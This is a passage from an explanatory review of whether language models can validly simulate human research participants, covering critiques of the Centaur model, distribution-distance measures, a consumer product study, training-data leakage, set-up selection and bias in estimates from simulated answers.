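- A familiar task with a new story, in which magic carpets replaced spaceships. Centaur scored 0.51, Llama 0.63 and the cognitive model 0.61.
- A game with three options of unknown value, where the most similar training experiment had two. The scores were 0.42, 0.62 and 0.98.
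- Logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training data. Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92.

Centaur also predicted behaviour well in six more experiments of kinds absent from its training. This is much better evidence of generalisation than a test on new participants alone, although some of the comparisons were undemanding. In the game with three options, a score of 0.98 corresponds to a probability of 38 per cent, barely above the 33 per cent from guessing at random. For logical reasoning, the researchers had no cognitive model to compare Centaur with, so the result shows only that fine-tuning improved the predictions.

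*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) raises a more serious objection to using Centaur in place of people. In the prediction tests, the model predicts a person's next choice from all their earlier ones. In a simulation there is no person, so the model has to continue from its own earlier choices.

A participant might pick option A for 50 rounds, notice that B now pays better, and pick B for the next 50. A rule that predicts "the same as last time" is right on 98 of the 99 rounds that have a previous choice. But if the same rule plays the game from its own previous choices, it repeats its first choice in every round, even after the other option starts to pay better.

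Centaur had a milder form of this problem. Namazova and colleagues had it play a game in which the better option changes halfway through. It adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama predicted the next choice less accurately but adapted better when it played alone. The researchers compared play in this game with a simple learning formula rather than human data, but they used human results in two other tests. In a game from Centaur's own training data, people explore more when they have more choices left in which to use what they learn, but Centaur didn't. In a card-sorting test that was not in the training data, Centaur made far more errors than people do.

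Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the exploration game on its own choices, and they reached a more favourable conclusion. Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people, and explored to a similar degree. They judged the earnings equivalent because the difference was reliably less than 3 points. That margin was generous, since it is slightly more than the standard deviation of the human scores. Players can also earn similar totals through different sequences of choices. The two research groups measured exploration differently, and their results on it still partly conflict.

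In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested what information Centaur uses. They took the four experiments that Centaur predicted best and removed the task instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models in all four. When they removed everything except the sequence of past choices, Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models in two. They conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in people's responses, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

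Centaur's high prediction scores partly reflect information from people's past choices. A company or researcher simulating a new experiment would have only the instructions and no human choices to continue from. Past choices are still a legitimate clue for predicting a person's next one, and Centaur did do better with the proper instructions.

Other objections concern explanation. *Centaur: A model without a theory* points out that the model lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. In a news story for *Science*, O'Grady (2025) reports critics' complaints that Centaur can recall far too many digits and respond at superhuman speed. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a model of this kind could fit almost any data with regular patterns, human or not. However, Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted human responses in a set of economic games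 with 64 per cent accuracy and those of an artificial agent with only 35 per cent. This shows that the trained model is tuned to people, but the same method might still work just as well on something else.

These objections matter less for simulation than for theory. Namazova and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, is useful without modelling how proteins fold. A simulator could likewise be useful without explaining anything, as long as it generates the right behaviour.

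Supporters use Centaur to generate data for developing theories. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes AI agents that designed experiments, ran them on 25 simulated participants at a time and wrote theories to fit the results. The researchers then tested the theories on ten human experiments and found that some could generalise to people. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes Centaur's output as often difficult to distinguish from human behaviour, but still requires continual checks of any simulator against new human data. Both approaches include further checks against human data, so they don't depend on heuristic validation alone.

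### Measuring the distance between two distributions

For many purposes, such as polling, it is enough to know how many people will choose each option, without knowing what a particular person would answer. The best method for predicting individual answers can be poor at predicting the distribution, and vice versa. If 60 per cent of a group say yes and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, predicting yes for everyone is right 60 per cent of the time but gets the distribution badly wrong. Predicting yes for a random 60 per cent of the group reproduces the distribution exactly, but is right only 52 per cent of the time on average (0.6² + 0.4²).

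A common measure for distributions is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. It is the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose that people and a simulator rate a product from 1 to 5:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5% | 5% | 15% | 35% | 40% |
| Simulator | 0% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0% |
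| People, running total | 5% | 10% | 25% | 60% | 100% |
| Simulator, running total | 0% | 10% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Gap between totals | 5 | 0 | 45 | 40 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 90 percentage points, so the distance is 0.90 steps. Dividing by the four steps between 1 and 5 rescales it to a range of 0 to 1, giving 0.225. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance uses the same table but takes only the largest gap, 0.45. Some researchers subtract this from 1 and report a KS similarity, which is 0.55 here.

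Kolluri and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to test whether fine-tuning helps with new experiments. They trained models on 170 of their 210 experiments and tested them on the other 40. Fine-tuning reduced the distance for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, by 26 per cent, from 0.205 to 0.151. GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, had a distance of 0.174.

Two baselines make these numbers easier to interpret. Assuming that every answer is equally common gives 0.203, so Qwen was no better than that before fine-tuning. The researchers also repeatedly drew new samples from the human answers and compared them with the full set, which gave 0.125, the closest match the data allow. Fine-tuning covered about two thirds of the distance between these baselines. Meanwhile, Qwen's accuracy on individual answers fell from 72.9 to 69.5 per cent, as one would expect from the yes-or-no example.

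The benefit was also smaller when the test differed more from the training data. For a smaller Llama model, the same training reduced the distance by 65 per cent on new conditions within experiments the model had partly seen, by 44 per cent on new outcome questions, and by 30 per cent on entirely new experiments. A researcher who validates a model on new conditions and then uses it for entirely new experiments should therefore expect a much smaller improvement.

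Baselines matter even more when the distances are small. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. On questions kept out of the training, its simulator scored 0.0449, a statistical model based on demographics scored 0.0509, and the national figure scored 0.0556. The simulator improved on the national figure by only about one answer in a hundred, although its score would look excellent without the baselines.

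### A product test with the right ratings and the wrong ranking

A study by the consultancy PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive shows how a good match between distributions can mislead a business. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans in total rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. The researchers gave a model each respondent's demographic traits and a picture of the product, then asked it the same question.

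When they asked for a number, the model nearly always gave a 3, while most people gave a 4 or a 5. GPT-4o's average KS similarity was only 0.26. So the researchers asked for a short written reaction instead and converted it into ratings:

1. They wrote five reference statements, one for each rating, ranging from unlikely to buy to likely to buy.
2. A second model turned the reaction and the statements into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and the researchers calculated how similar the reaction was to each statement.
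3. They subtracted the lowest similarity from all five and scaled the results to add up to 100 per cent.

For instance, similarities of 0.60, 0.62, 0.66, 0.72 and 0.70 become 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10 after the subtraction. Scaled to total 100 per cent, these become 0, 7, 20, 40 and 33 per cent. One reaction therefore yields a spread of ratings, here with an average of 4.0. The researchers repeated the conversion with six sets of statements and averaged the results.

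This raised GPT-4o's KS similarity to 0.88. To check whether the simulated consumers preferred the same products as the human respondents, the researchers correlated the average simulated and human ratings across the 57 surveys. They divided this correlation by the correlation between two random halves of the human respondents and got 90 per cent. The paper calls this 90 per cent of human test–retest reliability, although no consumer took a survey twice.

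The correlation itself was 0.72, so the simulated averages accounted for about half of the variation in the human ones. As with normalised accuracy, the best possible score is above 100 per cent. These figures imply that the two human halves correlated at about 0.80. A simulator that exactly reproduced the true average opinion of every product would correlate at about 0.89 (√0.80) with either half, and would score 112 per cent.

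Maier and colleagues then removed the demographic traits from the prompt. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the distributions became more realistic. KS similarity rose from about 0.8 to 0.91, and the average rating across all products matched the human average of 4.0. But the score for ranking products fell from 92 to 50 per cent with the best set of reference statements. With the average of all six sets, which the main results use, the score fell from 91 to 16 per cent.

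The simulator had started to give nearly every product the same favourable ratings. The distributions looked realistic because people also rated most of the products favourably, but the ratings contained almost no information about which products people preferred. A company that compared only the distributions would choose this version, then use it to decide which product to launch. It could discover the problem by also scoring a rule that gives every product the average distribution from the other surveys.

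The opposite mismatch occurred when the researchers asked the model directly for numerical ratings. The distributions matched the human ones very poorly, yet the ranking score was about 80 per cent, because the occasional 2 or 4 tended to go to the right products. These unrealistic ratings would be more useful for choosing between products than the realistic ones generated without demographics.

The full method did use information about the products. A conventional machine-learning model, trained on demographics and broad product features from half of the surveys, scored 65 per cent on ranking, compared with 88 per cent for the language model in the same test. However, Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, and acknowledge that the statements may work less well elsewhere. The human benchmark is also based on what people said they would buy,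 which may differ from what they do buy.

### Judges, theories, explanations and brain scans

Some researchers rely on evidence other than direct comparisons of answers. Hullman and colleagues describe several such arguments, most of them weaker than the comparisons above.

Some studies test whether people can tell simulated responses from human ones, as Argyle and colleagues did when they showed word lists to judges. In *Generative Agents* (2023), 100 participants compared interview answers from simulated characters with answers that people had written for the same characters. Such tests can show that each answer is believable, but a set of believable answers may still include too many enthusiastic answers and too few sceptical ones. Failing such a test also doesn't prove that a simulator is inaccurate. In the Colgate study, simulated comments were much more detailed than human ones, which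 were often as short as "It's good", so a judge could probably have spotted them even where the ratings were accurate.

Agreement with economic theory is a weak test for a different reason, which is that people often depart from the theory. In one task that Toubia and colleagues used, the digital twins always chose the strategy that theory recommends, but only about 30 per cent of people did. Researchers can also count both agreement with theory and departures from it as successes. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Brand and colleagues in which simulated demand mostly fell as prices rose, as theory predicts. Brand and colleagues took this as support for the simulator, but they also saw the exceptions as promising because they might reveal new facts about consumers.

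Experts sometimes judge whether simulated results look right, for example by visually checking whether a simulated series of public emotions during the covid-19 pandemic shows the expected trends. This can catch obvious mistakes, but not errors that match the experts' own mistaken expectations.

The reasons a model gives for its answers are similarly unreliable as evidence. Xie and colleagues examined whether models' explanations fitted their choices in trust games, but Hullman and colleagues point to research in which such explanations left out parts of the prompt that had changed the answer. An explanation is more useful when researchers can test it separately. Binz and colleagues had a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, explain how people chose between two products, turned its explanation into a formula and found that it predicted the choices better than three existing formulas. The support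 came from the human choices, and the explanation would have been just as plausible without them.

Finally, Binz and colleagues tested whether Centaur's internal activity could predict human brain activity. It predicted brain scans of 94 people performing a decision task better than Llama's did. In a second test, with scans of five people reading sentences, the improvement in correlation was 0.007, with a confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.013, and it was not significant in any single layer of the model. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes the broader inference from matching behaviour to human-like mechanisms. Predicting brain activity is even weaker evidence that a model can simulate a survey, because a model's activity can follow what a person is seeing or deciding without the model giving the answers that people would give to a different question.

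## Could the match come from memorised results or from choosing the best set-up?

Memorisation and selection can both make a match look better than it is. A model's training data may include the results it is supposed to predict, and researchers who try many prompts and settings may report the one that happened to fit best. Memorisation doesn't explain all of the agreement, because models have also predicted results that were unpublished when their training data ended. Selection is harder to rule out, and it can make a mediocre simulator look accurate on a small benchmark.

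### How a model can have read the answer

Training leakage means that a study's materials or results are in a model's training text. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) compares it to an exam that repeats the homework questions. A good mark could mean that the students learned the subject or memorised the answers, and a teacher needs new questions to find out which.

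The risk of memorisation is greatest for famous experiments. Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a reference line, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the group about 37 per cent of the time. Textbooks and websites have described this result for decades, so a simulator that also conforms may be repeating what they say, or it may be reacting to the group in the prompt much as people do. We can't tell which by comparing its answers with Asch's data, and the difference matters because a simulator that repeats the textbook is no help with a new experiment.

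If a model's training data contain the benchmark's results, the comparison measures recall. The researcher will rely on the model to predict results in the target setting, which the training data can't contain. Training on material about the same topic is not a problem in itself. A model that predicts a new study well because it was trained on a hundred older ones is drawing on past research as an expert does, and it will probably be useful for the next study too.

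Researchers seldom check for this. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that compared language models with human participants. Hullman and colleagues report that only one of the 53 studies in that review, by Hewitt and colleagues, tested a model on new scenarios.

### How much leakage can add

*Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports a controlled experiment with models that look for security flaws in code. When the researchers put 20 per cent of the test cases into the training data, the F1 score rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose further, almost in proportion, as they added more test cases.

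In a less artificial example, *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation. When told to forecast as if from an earlier date, ChatGPT was about as accurate as standard methods. When asked to forecast the real future, it was mostly inaccurate. Leakage is a likely reason for the difference, since telling a model to ignore later events doesn't remove them from what it has learned. But the forecasts of the real future were also out of date, so the model may have lacked recent economic news.

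The most direct evidence on simulated participants comes from *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), which re-ran classic experiments on open-weight models. Each experiment had a textbook version and an invented version with the same structure. For Asch's conformity experiment, the invented version used made-up strings of symbols instead of lines. Bose also varied whether the prompt named the experiment. The table shows how often gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model, went along with the group.

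| | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook version | 0% | 83.3% |
| Invented version | 0% | 39.2% |

The model gave the group's answer only when the prompt named the experiment, even in the textbook version, which its training data almost certainly described. In some of the conforming answers, it stated the correct line and then gave the group's answer anyway. The name may cue the model to recall Asch's result, but "Asch conformity experiment" also strongly hints that it should conform, and Bose acknowledges that this hint alone may explain the conformity.

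Only the invented version with the name produced a rate near the human rate of 37 per cent. A researcher who had run that version alone might have reported a successful replication.

Llama 3.3 70B hardly conformed in any of the four conditions. It did so only when the prompt both named the experiment and described the participant as agreeable, and its rate was then 46.2 per cent in the textbook version and 3.8 per cent in the invented one. One would expect this gap if the model were reproducing a particular experiment from its training data. With the same prompt, gpt-oss-120B's rate fell only from 96.7 to 85.8 per cent, so memorisation of the textbook task can't explain most of its conformity.

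### What the usual tests can rule out

The simplest test uses studies published after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its developer says the training data end. This only partly rules out memorised results. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), a paper about a physics competition, points out that the cutoff usually refers to pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers can still add newer material during post-training, a later stage, right up to the model's release. Drafts of the studies may also have circulated before publication, as with the economics field experiments.

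Comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff may not show whether a model relied on memorised results either. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 predicted research topics correctly 74 per cent of the time for earlier periods and 73 per cent for later ones. Given the margin of error, accuracy could be nearly 9 percentage points higher for the earlier periods or 5 points higher for the later ones. The topics may also have differed in difficulty between periods, which could hide an effect of leakage or look like one.

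Another test is to ask the model to recall the study. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometrics paper, describes a version in which researchers give a model the first half of a US congressional bill's description and ask for the rest. A word-for-word answer is strong evidence that the model was trained on the text, but a wrong answer is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because training on a text can improve a model's answers even if the model can't recite it.

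Testing a model on altered versions, such as Bose's, avoids the need to know what it has read. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording the questions in a knowledge test lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points in law and in ethics, but by 2.1 in history. A large drop suggests that the model relied on familiar wording, although the new wording may also have been harder to follow. In experiments, people may respond differently to the altered version too, so the researcher cannot tell whether a change in the simulator's behaviour is an error or an accurate prediction without also running that version on people.

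Unpublished studies are the best material for testing whether a match comes from memorised results. GPT-4's correlation with human results stayed high on the ones that Ashokkumar and her co-authors used. But unpublished studies are hard to obtain, and once their results are public, later models may train on them.

### Predicting results that nobody had published

The most thorough check for leakage so far is economist Eva Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). Vivalt had six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, without web access, predict effect sizes from the plans that researchers register before running an experiment. The studies covered subjects including AI tutoring, school phone bans and HIV medication, and their results first became public in 2026, after the training cutoff of the model making the prediction. The main sample has 1,459 effects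 from 36 papers.

The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested only on papers from May 2026 onwards, which left 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its mean error was 0.098. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, these errors would be about 1.3 and 2.5 points.

As with GPT-4's equivalence tests, these errors mean little unless they are compared with those of simpler forecasts. They are reported as mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses. Taking the square root converts it back to standard deviations.

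| Forecast for papers from May 2026 onwards | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for every effect | 0.040 | 0.20 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.15 |

Astra's squared error was roughly half that of a forecast of zero, but the typical error fell only from 0.20 to 0.15 standard deviations. Some of the remaining error is sampling error in the human results, which no forecast could remove. Vivalt subtracted this sampling error for the effects where that was possible, which left squared errors of 0.015 for Astra and 0.038 for the zero forecast.

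Could the models have seen the results anyway? Vivalt screened the papers in three ways:

- A search for the earliest public version of each paper's results removed those that had appeared too early.
- A second search looked for individual findings in companion papers, talks, CVs and news coverage. It turned up seminar abstracts, presentation slides and an early programme report, and Vivalt dropped the whole paper if any result had come out.
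- The models themselves had to report any result they recalled. They flagged none in the remaining papers, but did flag some in papers that Vivalt had already excluded, so the question was capable of catching leaks.

If leaked results were responsible for most of the accuracy, the older models should have done much worse than they did. GPT-5.1's training data end in September 2024, and OpenAI released it in November 2025, so even its post-training came before any of these results were public. Its squared error was still a quarter lower than that of forecasting zero. Claude Opus 4.6, with training data up to August 2025, scored 0.023, almost as well as Astra.

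Results can also leak through the prompt. For example, the registered plan for a study of racial discrimination in nursing home admissions included pilot results with differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points. Three papers had plans that contained pilot findings, and excluding them removed 611 of the 862 effects. Astra's squared error on the rest was 0.023, compared with 0.044 for predicting zero every time, so its advantage was about the same as on the full set.

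Memorisation is therefore not a good explanation for these forecasts. It is less certain that they would be as good for other studies, because Vivalt could match only a fraction of more than 14,000 possible questions to published results, and experiments with detailed plans may be the easiest to predict.

### Forecasting a result is not simulating respondents

Vivalt's models read a plan and predicted a number, rather than answering as participants whose responses were then used to calculate an effect. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found that people's average forecasts also predict the results of research projects quite well, though they overestimate the effects. Forecasting results well doesn't show that a person or a model can fill in a questionnaire as many different people would.

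Forecasting and simulation can go wrong in different ways. A model asked for a forecast may draw on earlier research showing that text-message reminders have small effects. A simulator has to derive the effect from the difference between simulated people who got a reminder and those who didn't, and it can exaggerate that difference even if the same model would have forecast it correctly. GPT-4's simulated effects were about twice the real ones. In Vivalt's data, by contrast, lines fitted to the three newest models' forecasts and the actual results had slopes between 0.86 and 0.90, where 1 would mean the forecasts were the right size. The models and studies differ, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods.

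A forecast can also indicate how large its error is likely to be. Vivalt asked six models for a range that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time, and for five of them it did so between 75 and 83 per cent of the time. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors. A researcher who only needs the size of an effect may do better to ask for a forecast directly. But the forecasts can't validate a silicon sample, which researchers also use to study how answers vary and relate to one another. The unseen studies in the *Nature* paper are better evidence for whether a silicon sample is valid, because GPT-4 answered as individual Americans in those studies.

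### How much the set-up changes the answer

Even without leaked results, a simulator's output depends on set-up choices that have little to do with the people it represents. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 200 Americans and asked for their views on 30 policies. They shuffled the order of the traits 100 times, keeping the wording and information the same. On 13 of the policies, the highest and lowest estimates of support differed by at least 10 points. Estimated support for limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21 to 41 per cent.

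These are the extremes of 100 attempts. The standard deviations were between 1.3 and 4.0 points, so two orders picked at random would typically differ by about 1.5 to 4.5 points, and part of that difference may come from the model's ordinary randomness. Order is therefore a smaller problem for someone who picks one without looking at the results than for someone who can choose among all 100. The choice of model mattered more, with the average error in estimated support ranging from 8 to 24 points across about 30 models.

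Researchers make many such choices, a problem that methodologists call analytic flexibility. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, simulated 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether the world is just and one on feelings towards black and white Americans. Cummins used 252 set-ups, which differed in four respects:

- the model;
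- its temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more or less random, or for some models the amount of reasoning;
- how much the persona prompt said about the person;
- whether the questions came together or separately.

The human answers to the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so two researchers with equally defensible set-ups could have reached opposite conclusions. The best set-up gave 0.24 at a temperature of 1, but −0.18 at 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5. Set-ups with the temperature at zero, which minimises randomness, covered the same range, so randomness in the answers is not the main reason for the spread.

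Cummins also repeated the study in which Argyle and colleagues compared associations between survey answers. Across the 53 set-ups that produced usable data, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The correlation in the original simulation was 0.72.

One response is to average the results of many set-ups instead of choosing one. The simulated correlations between the two questionnaires averaged 0.21, close to the human figure. However, *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and four common types of prompt on 12 classic studies and found that simple combinations of models did not reliably improve agreement with people.

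Vivalt's forecasts were much more stable. When a request was repeated, the new forecasts had an average correlation of 0.97 with the originals, and neither of two alternative prompts consistently changed the accuracy. The forecasts may have been more stable because the models were newer, or because forecasting a number is less sensitive to wording than role-playing a person.

### Picking the best of 20

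Suppose that a researcher tries 20 set-ups on a benchmark of 30 experiments and counts how often each gets the direction of the effect right. All of them are equally good and would be right 70 per cent of the time in the long run. On 30 experiments, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) = 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points.

Some set-ups will score 60 per cent and others 80. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 85 per cent on average. The researcher reports the best score, perhaps with a plausible explanation for it, and then uses that set-up on new experiments, where it is right 70 per cent of the time. Nobody has cheated and every score is correct, but the researcher has treated the highest of 20 scores as if it were the only one.

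A larger benchmark reduces the problem. With 300 experiments, the best score would average about 75 per cent. The problem is also smaller if the set-ups tend to make the same mistakes, because the 20 set-ups then amount to fewer than 20 separate attempts.

Cummins shows the same thing happening with real data. Cummins split the 85 people into two halves and picked the set-up that came closest to the human correlation in one half, with 0.169 compared with 0.165. In the other half, the simulated correlation was −0.02 and the human one 0.357, so the error grew from 0.003 to 0.381. In the repeat of Argyle and colleagues' study, which had 500 respondents, the best set-up's score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

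AI companies have the same incentive. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that some game public rankings by testing many variants of a model.

### Held-out cases and preregistration

The standard remedy is to hold out some of the human data, choose the set-up using the rest, and score it once on the held-out cases. In the example, the winning set-up would get about 70 per cent on 30 new experiments, give or take chance variation. The researcher should not try another prompt after a disappointing score, because the held-out cases would then become part of the selection.

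Cummins held out people but kept the same questions, as in the first test of Centaur, so the score of 0.804 applies only to other respondents in the same survey. The set-up that produced this score, GPT-3.5 Turbo with full profiles and a temperature of 1.5, was the best at reproducing that survey's associations, but it did worse than nearly three quarters of the set-ups on the correlation between the two questionnaires. Holding out cases doesn't remove leakage either, because if a model's training data included every study in a benchmark, it included the held-out studies too.

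Preregistration limits selection by making researchers commit in advance to a set-up, a benchmark and a standard of success. Cummins recommends it, and advises researchers to list the reasonable set-ups and report all their results so that readers can see whether the chosen one is typical. But preregistration is easier to evade with simulations than with human experiments, which cost too much to run 20 times in secret. A researcher can test 20 prompts on existing data in an afternoon and then preregister the one that best matches it.

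If the researcher registers the simulated results before anyone has collected the human data, the model cannot have memorised the human results, and the researcher cannot have chosen the prompt that best matched them. The drawback is that someone must still run the study on people.

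## Why can accurate predictions still give wrong estimates?

A simulator can come close to almost every human answer and still give a wrong estimate. Most estimates are differences between groups or conditions, and small errors can add up when one average is subtracted from another. If a simulator's answers are three points too high for women and three points too low for men, both averages are close, but the gap between them is wrong by six points. This can happen even if the model has never seen the results and nobody chose the set-up because it scored well.

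### What plug-in use requires

Plug-in use means putting simulated responses into an analysis as if people had given them, without any correction. In *Large Language Models*, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan work out when this is justified. They make no assumptions about how a model works inside, so their results apply to future models too. Most of their examples concern labelling texts, such as sorting bills in Congress by topic, but they extend the argument to simulated participants. In that case, the text is a questionnaire or an experimental design, and the simulator has to reproduce the average or most common human response to it.

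Plug-in use is valid when there is no training leakage and the simulated responses preserve the population averages that define the quantity of interest. For example, mean support for a policy is the number *m* for which the average of (answer − *m*) is zero, so simulated answers with a different average give a different *m*. Treatment effects and regression coefficients are defined similarly, using averages within groups or averages of answers multiplied by a characteristic such as age.

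Hullman and colleagues summarise these conditions and call them "sufficient" in one place and "necessary" in another. The proofs in *Large Language Models* support both words, but for different claims:

- The absence of leakage is necessary and sufficient for a simulator's accuracy on the cases checked to be a fair guide to its accuracy on the wider set of cases they represent.
- Without leakage, unchanged averages are sufficient for a correct estimate of one particular quantity, given enough data. Many of the individual answers can still be wrong.
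- Without leakage, an exact match with the human response in every case is necessary (and sufficient) for a simulator to be safe for every quantity in every population.

"No leakage" here still allows the model to have seen some of the cases in training, as long as whether it saw a case is unrelated to whether the researcher checks it. Suppose a researcher lists 1,000 versions of a game and tries a random 100 of them on people. The simulator's score on those 100 is a fair estimate of its score on all 1,000, even if half of them were in the training data. It can't be used to estimate the simulator's score on versions that aren't on the list.

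The condition about averages is harder to satisfy because it nearly restates the goal. For a population mean, it requires the simulated mean to equal the human mean. Agreement in another study can't establish that the two are equal, and Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who could be confident of this would hardly need the simulation.

A simulator that is nearly right for every group can still misestimate the difference between groups. If each group's simulated average is within 3 points of the human one, the overall mean is also within 3 points, but the gap between two groups can be off by as much as 6. Many effects in social science are no bigger than 4 points, and a true gap of 4 could come out anywhere between −2 and 10. *Large Language Models* proves more generally that a guarantee of small errors limits the bias in an estimate without ruling it out.

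### Errors that differ between groups

The size of the bias is easy to derive for a regression, the standard way to relate answers to a characteristic. Let *Z* be 1 for people in one group and 0 for people in the other. Write *h* for the human answer, *s* for the simulated one, and *e* = *s* − *h* for the error. The coefficient on *Z*, which here is just the gap between the two groups' averages, is Cov(*Z*, *h*) / Var(*Z*). The covariance (Cov) measures how far two quantities vary together, and the variance (Var) measures how much one varies. Since *s* = *h* + *e*, using the simulated answers gives

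Cov(*Z*, *s*) / Var(*Z*) = Cov(*Z*, *h*) / Var(*Z*) + Cov(*Z*, *e*) / Var(*Z*).

The last term is the bias. It is zero if the errors have nothing to do with *Z*, however large they are. Here is an example with two groups of equal size:

| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 54 | 50 | 4 |
| Error | +3 | −3 | 6 |
| Simulated average | 57 | 47 | 10 |

With half the people in each group, Var(*Z*) is 0.25 and Cov(*Z*, *e*) is 1.5, so the bias is 1.5 / 0.25 = 6. The simulator's errors average zero, so it gets the overall mean of 52 exactly right, but it turns a gap of 4 into one of 10. Being off by 3 points on a 100-point scale would normally count as excellent accuracy. If the errors had the opposite signs, the simulated gap would be −2, and the researcher would conclude that the wrong group had the higher average.

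A simulator that is 20 points too high for everyone would still get the gap between two groups right, because the error cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. A second simulator could have a smaller average error but get the gap wrong because its errors differ between the groups. Someone choosing between the two by average error would pick the second.

Researchers can also use simulated answers as an explanatory variable in a regression instead of the outcome, for example to explain real donations with simulated political attitudes. *Large Language Models* notes that the bias is then more complicated and that even random errors cause it. If true attitudes have a variance of 9 and random errors add 3, the coefficient shrinks to 9 / 12, or three quarters, of its true value. Errors related to other causes of donating can also push the coefficient up or down.

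Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration by Egami and colleagues (2024) that used computer-generated data. A model's yes-or-no labels agreed with human labels 90 per cent of the time, but using the model's labels in a regression biased the estimate by roughly 30 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, contained it only about 40 per cent of the time.

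A simulator that predicts 90 per cent of answers correctly can still badly misestimate the difference between two groups. Suppose that 60 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another would say yes, a gap of 10 points, and that the simulator is 90 per cent accurate in both groups. If all its mistakes are false yeses in the first group and false noes in the second, the shares become 70 and 40 per cent, and the gap triples to 30 points. If the mistakes go the other way, the gap becomes −10 points. Even if every answer has the same 10 per cent chance of being flipped, the expected shares are 58 and 50 per cent, and the gap shrinks to 8 points.

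The confidence intervals fail because they allow for random variation between samples but not for a constant error. In the earlier example, where a gap of 4 came out as 10, suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 25 and the researcher simulates 200 people per group. The margin of error is about 5 points, and the interval contains the true gap about a third of the time. With 2,000 people per group, the margin is about 1.6 points, and the interval almost never contains the true gap.

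### The same errors in an experiment

In an experiment, *Z* marks the condition instead of the group, and the same arithmetic applies.

| | Treatment | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Simulator with errors of +20 and +20 | 73 | 70 | 3 |
| Simulator with errors of +2 and −2 | 55 | 48 | 7 |

If a simulator's average answers are 20 points too high in both the treatment and control groups, the error cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other, and the estimated effect is still correct. If a second simulator is off by only 2 points in each group, but in opposite directions, its estimate is off by 4 points, which can more than double a small effect. Comparing the answers themselves would still favour the second simulator, because its averages are much closer to the human ones.

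Perkowski (2025), whose framework Hullman and colleagues summarise, sets out when experiments on digital twins give unbiased effect estimates. In the basic version, a twin's answer is the person's own answer plus three errors: one specific to the person, one specific to the condition, and random noise. Each twin answers under both conditions, so the personal error cancels out, and the bias in the estimated effect is the difference between the two condition errors. Perkowski's "treatment-invariant simulation assumption" is that this difference is zero, which in this model is necessary and sufficient for an unbiased estimate.

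In a second version, the error from the condition depends on the person. Suppose a message moves simulated conservatives 6 points too far up and simulated liberals 6 points too far down. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the errors cancel and the estimated average effect is right, although the estimate for each group is off by 6 points. In a sample of 70 per cent conservatives and 30 per cent liberals, the estimated average effect is 2.4 points too high. Perkowski requires in this version that the errors average out over the people in the study, so a simulator can meet the requirement in one sample and fail it in another.

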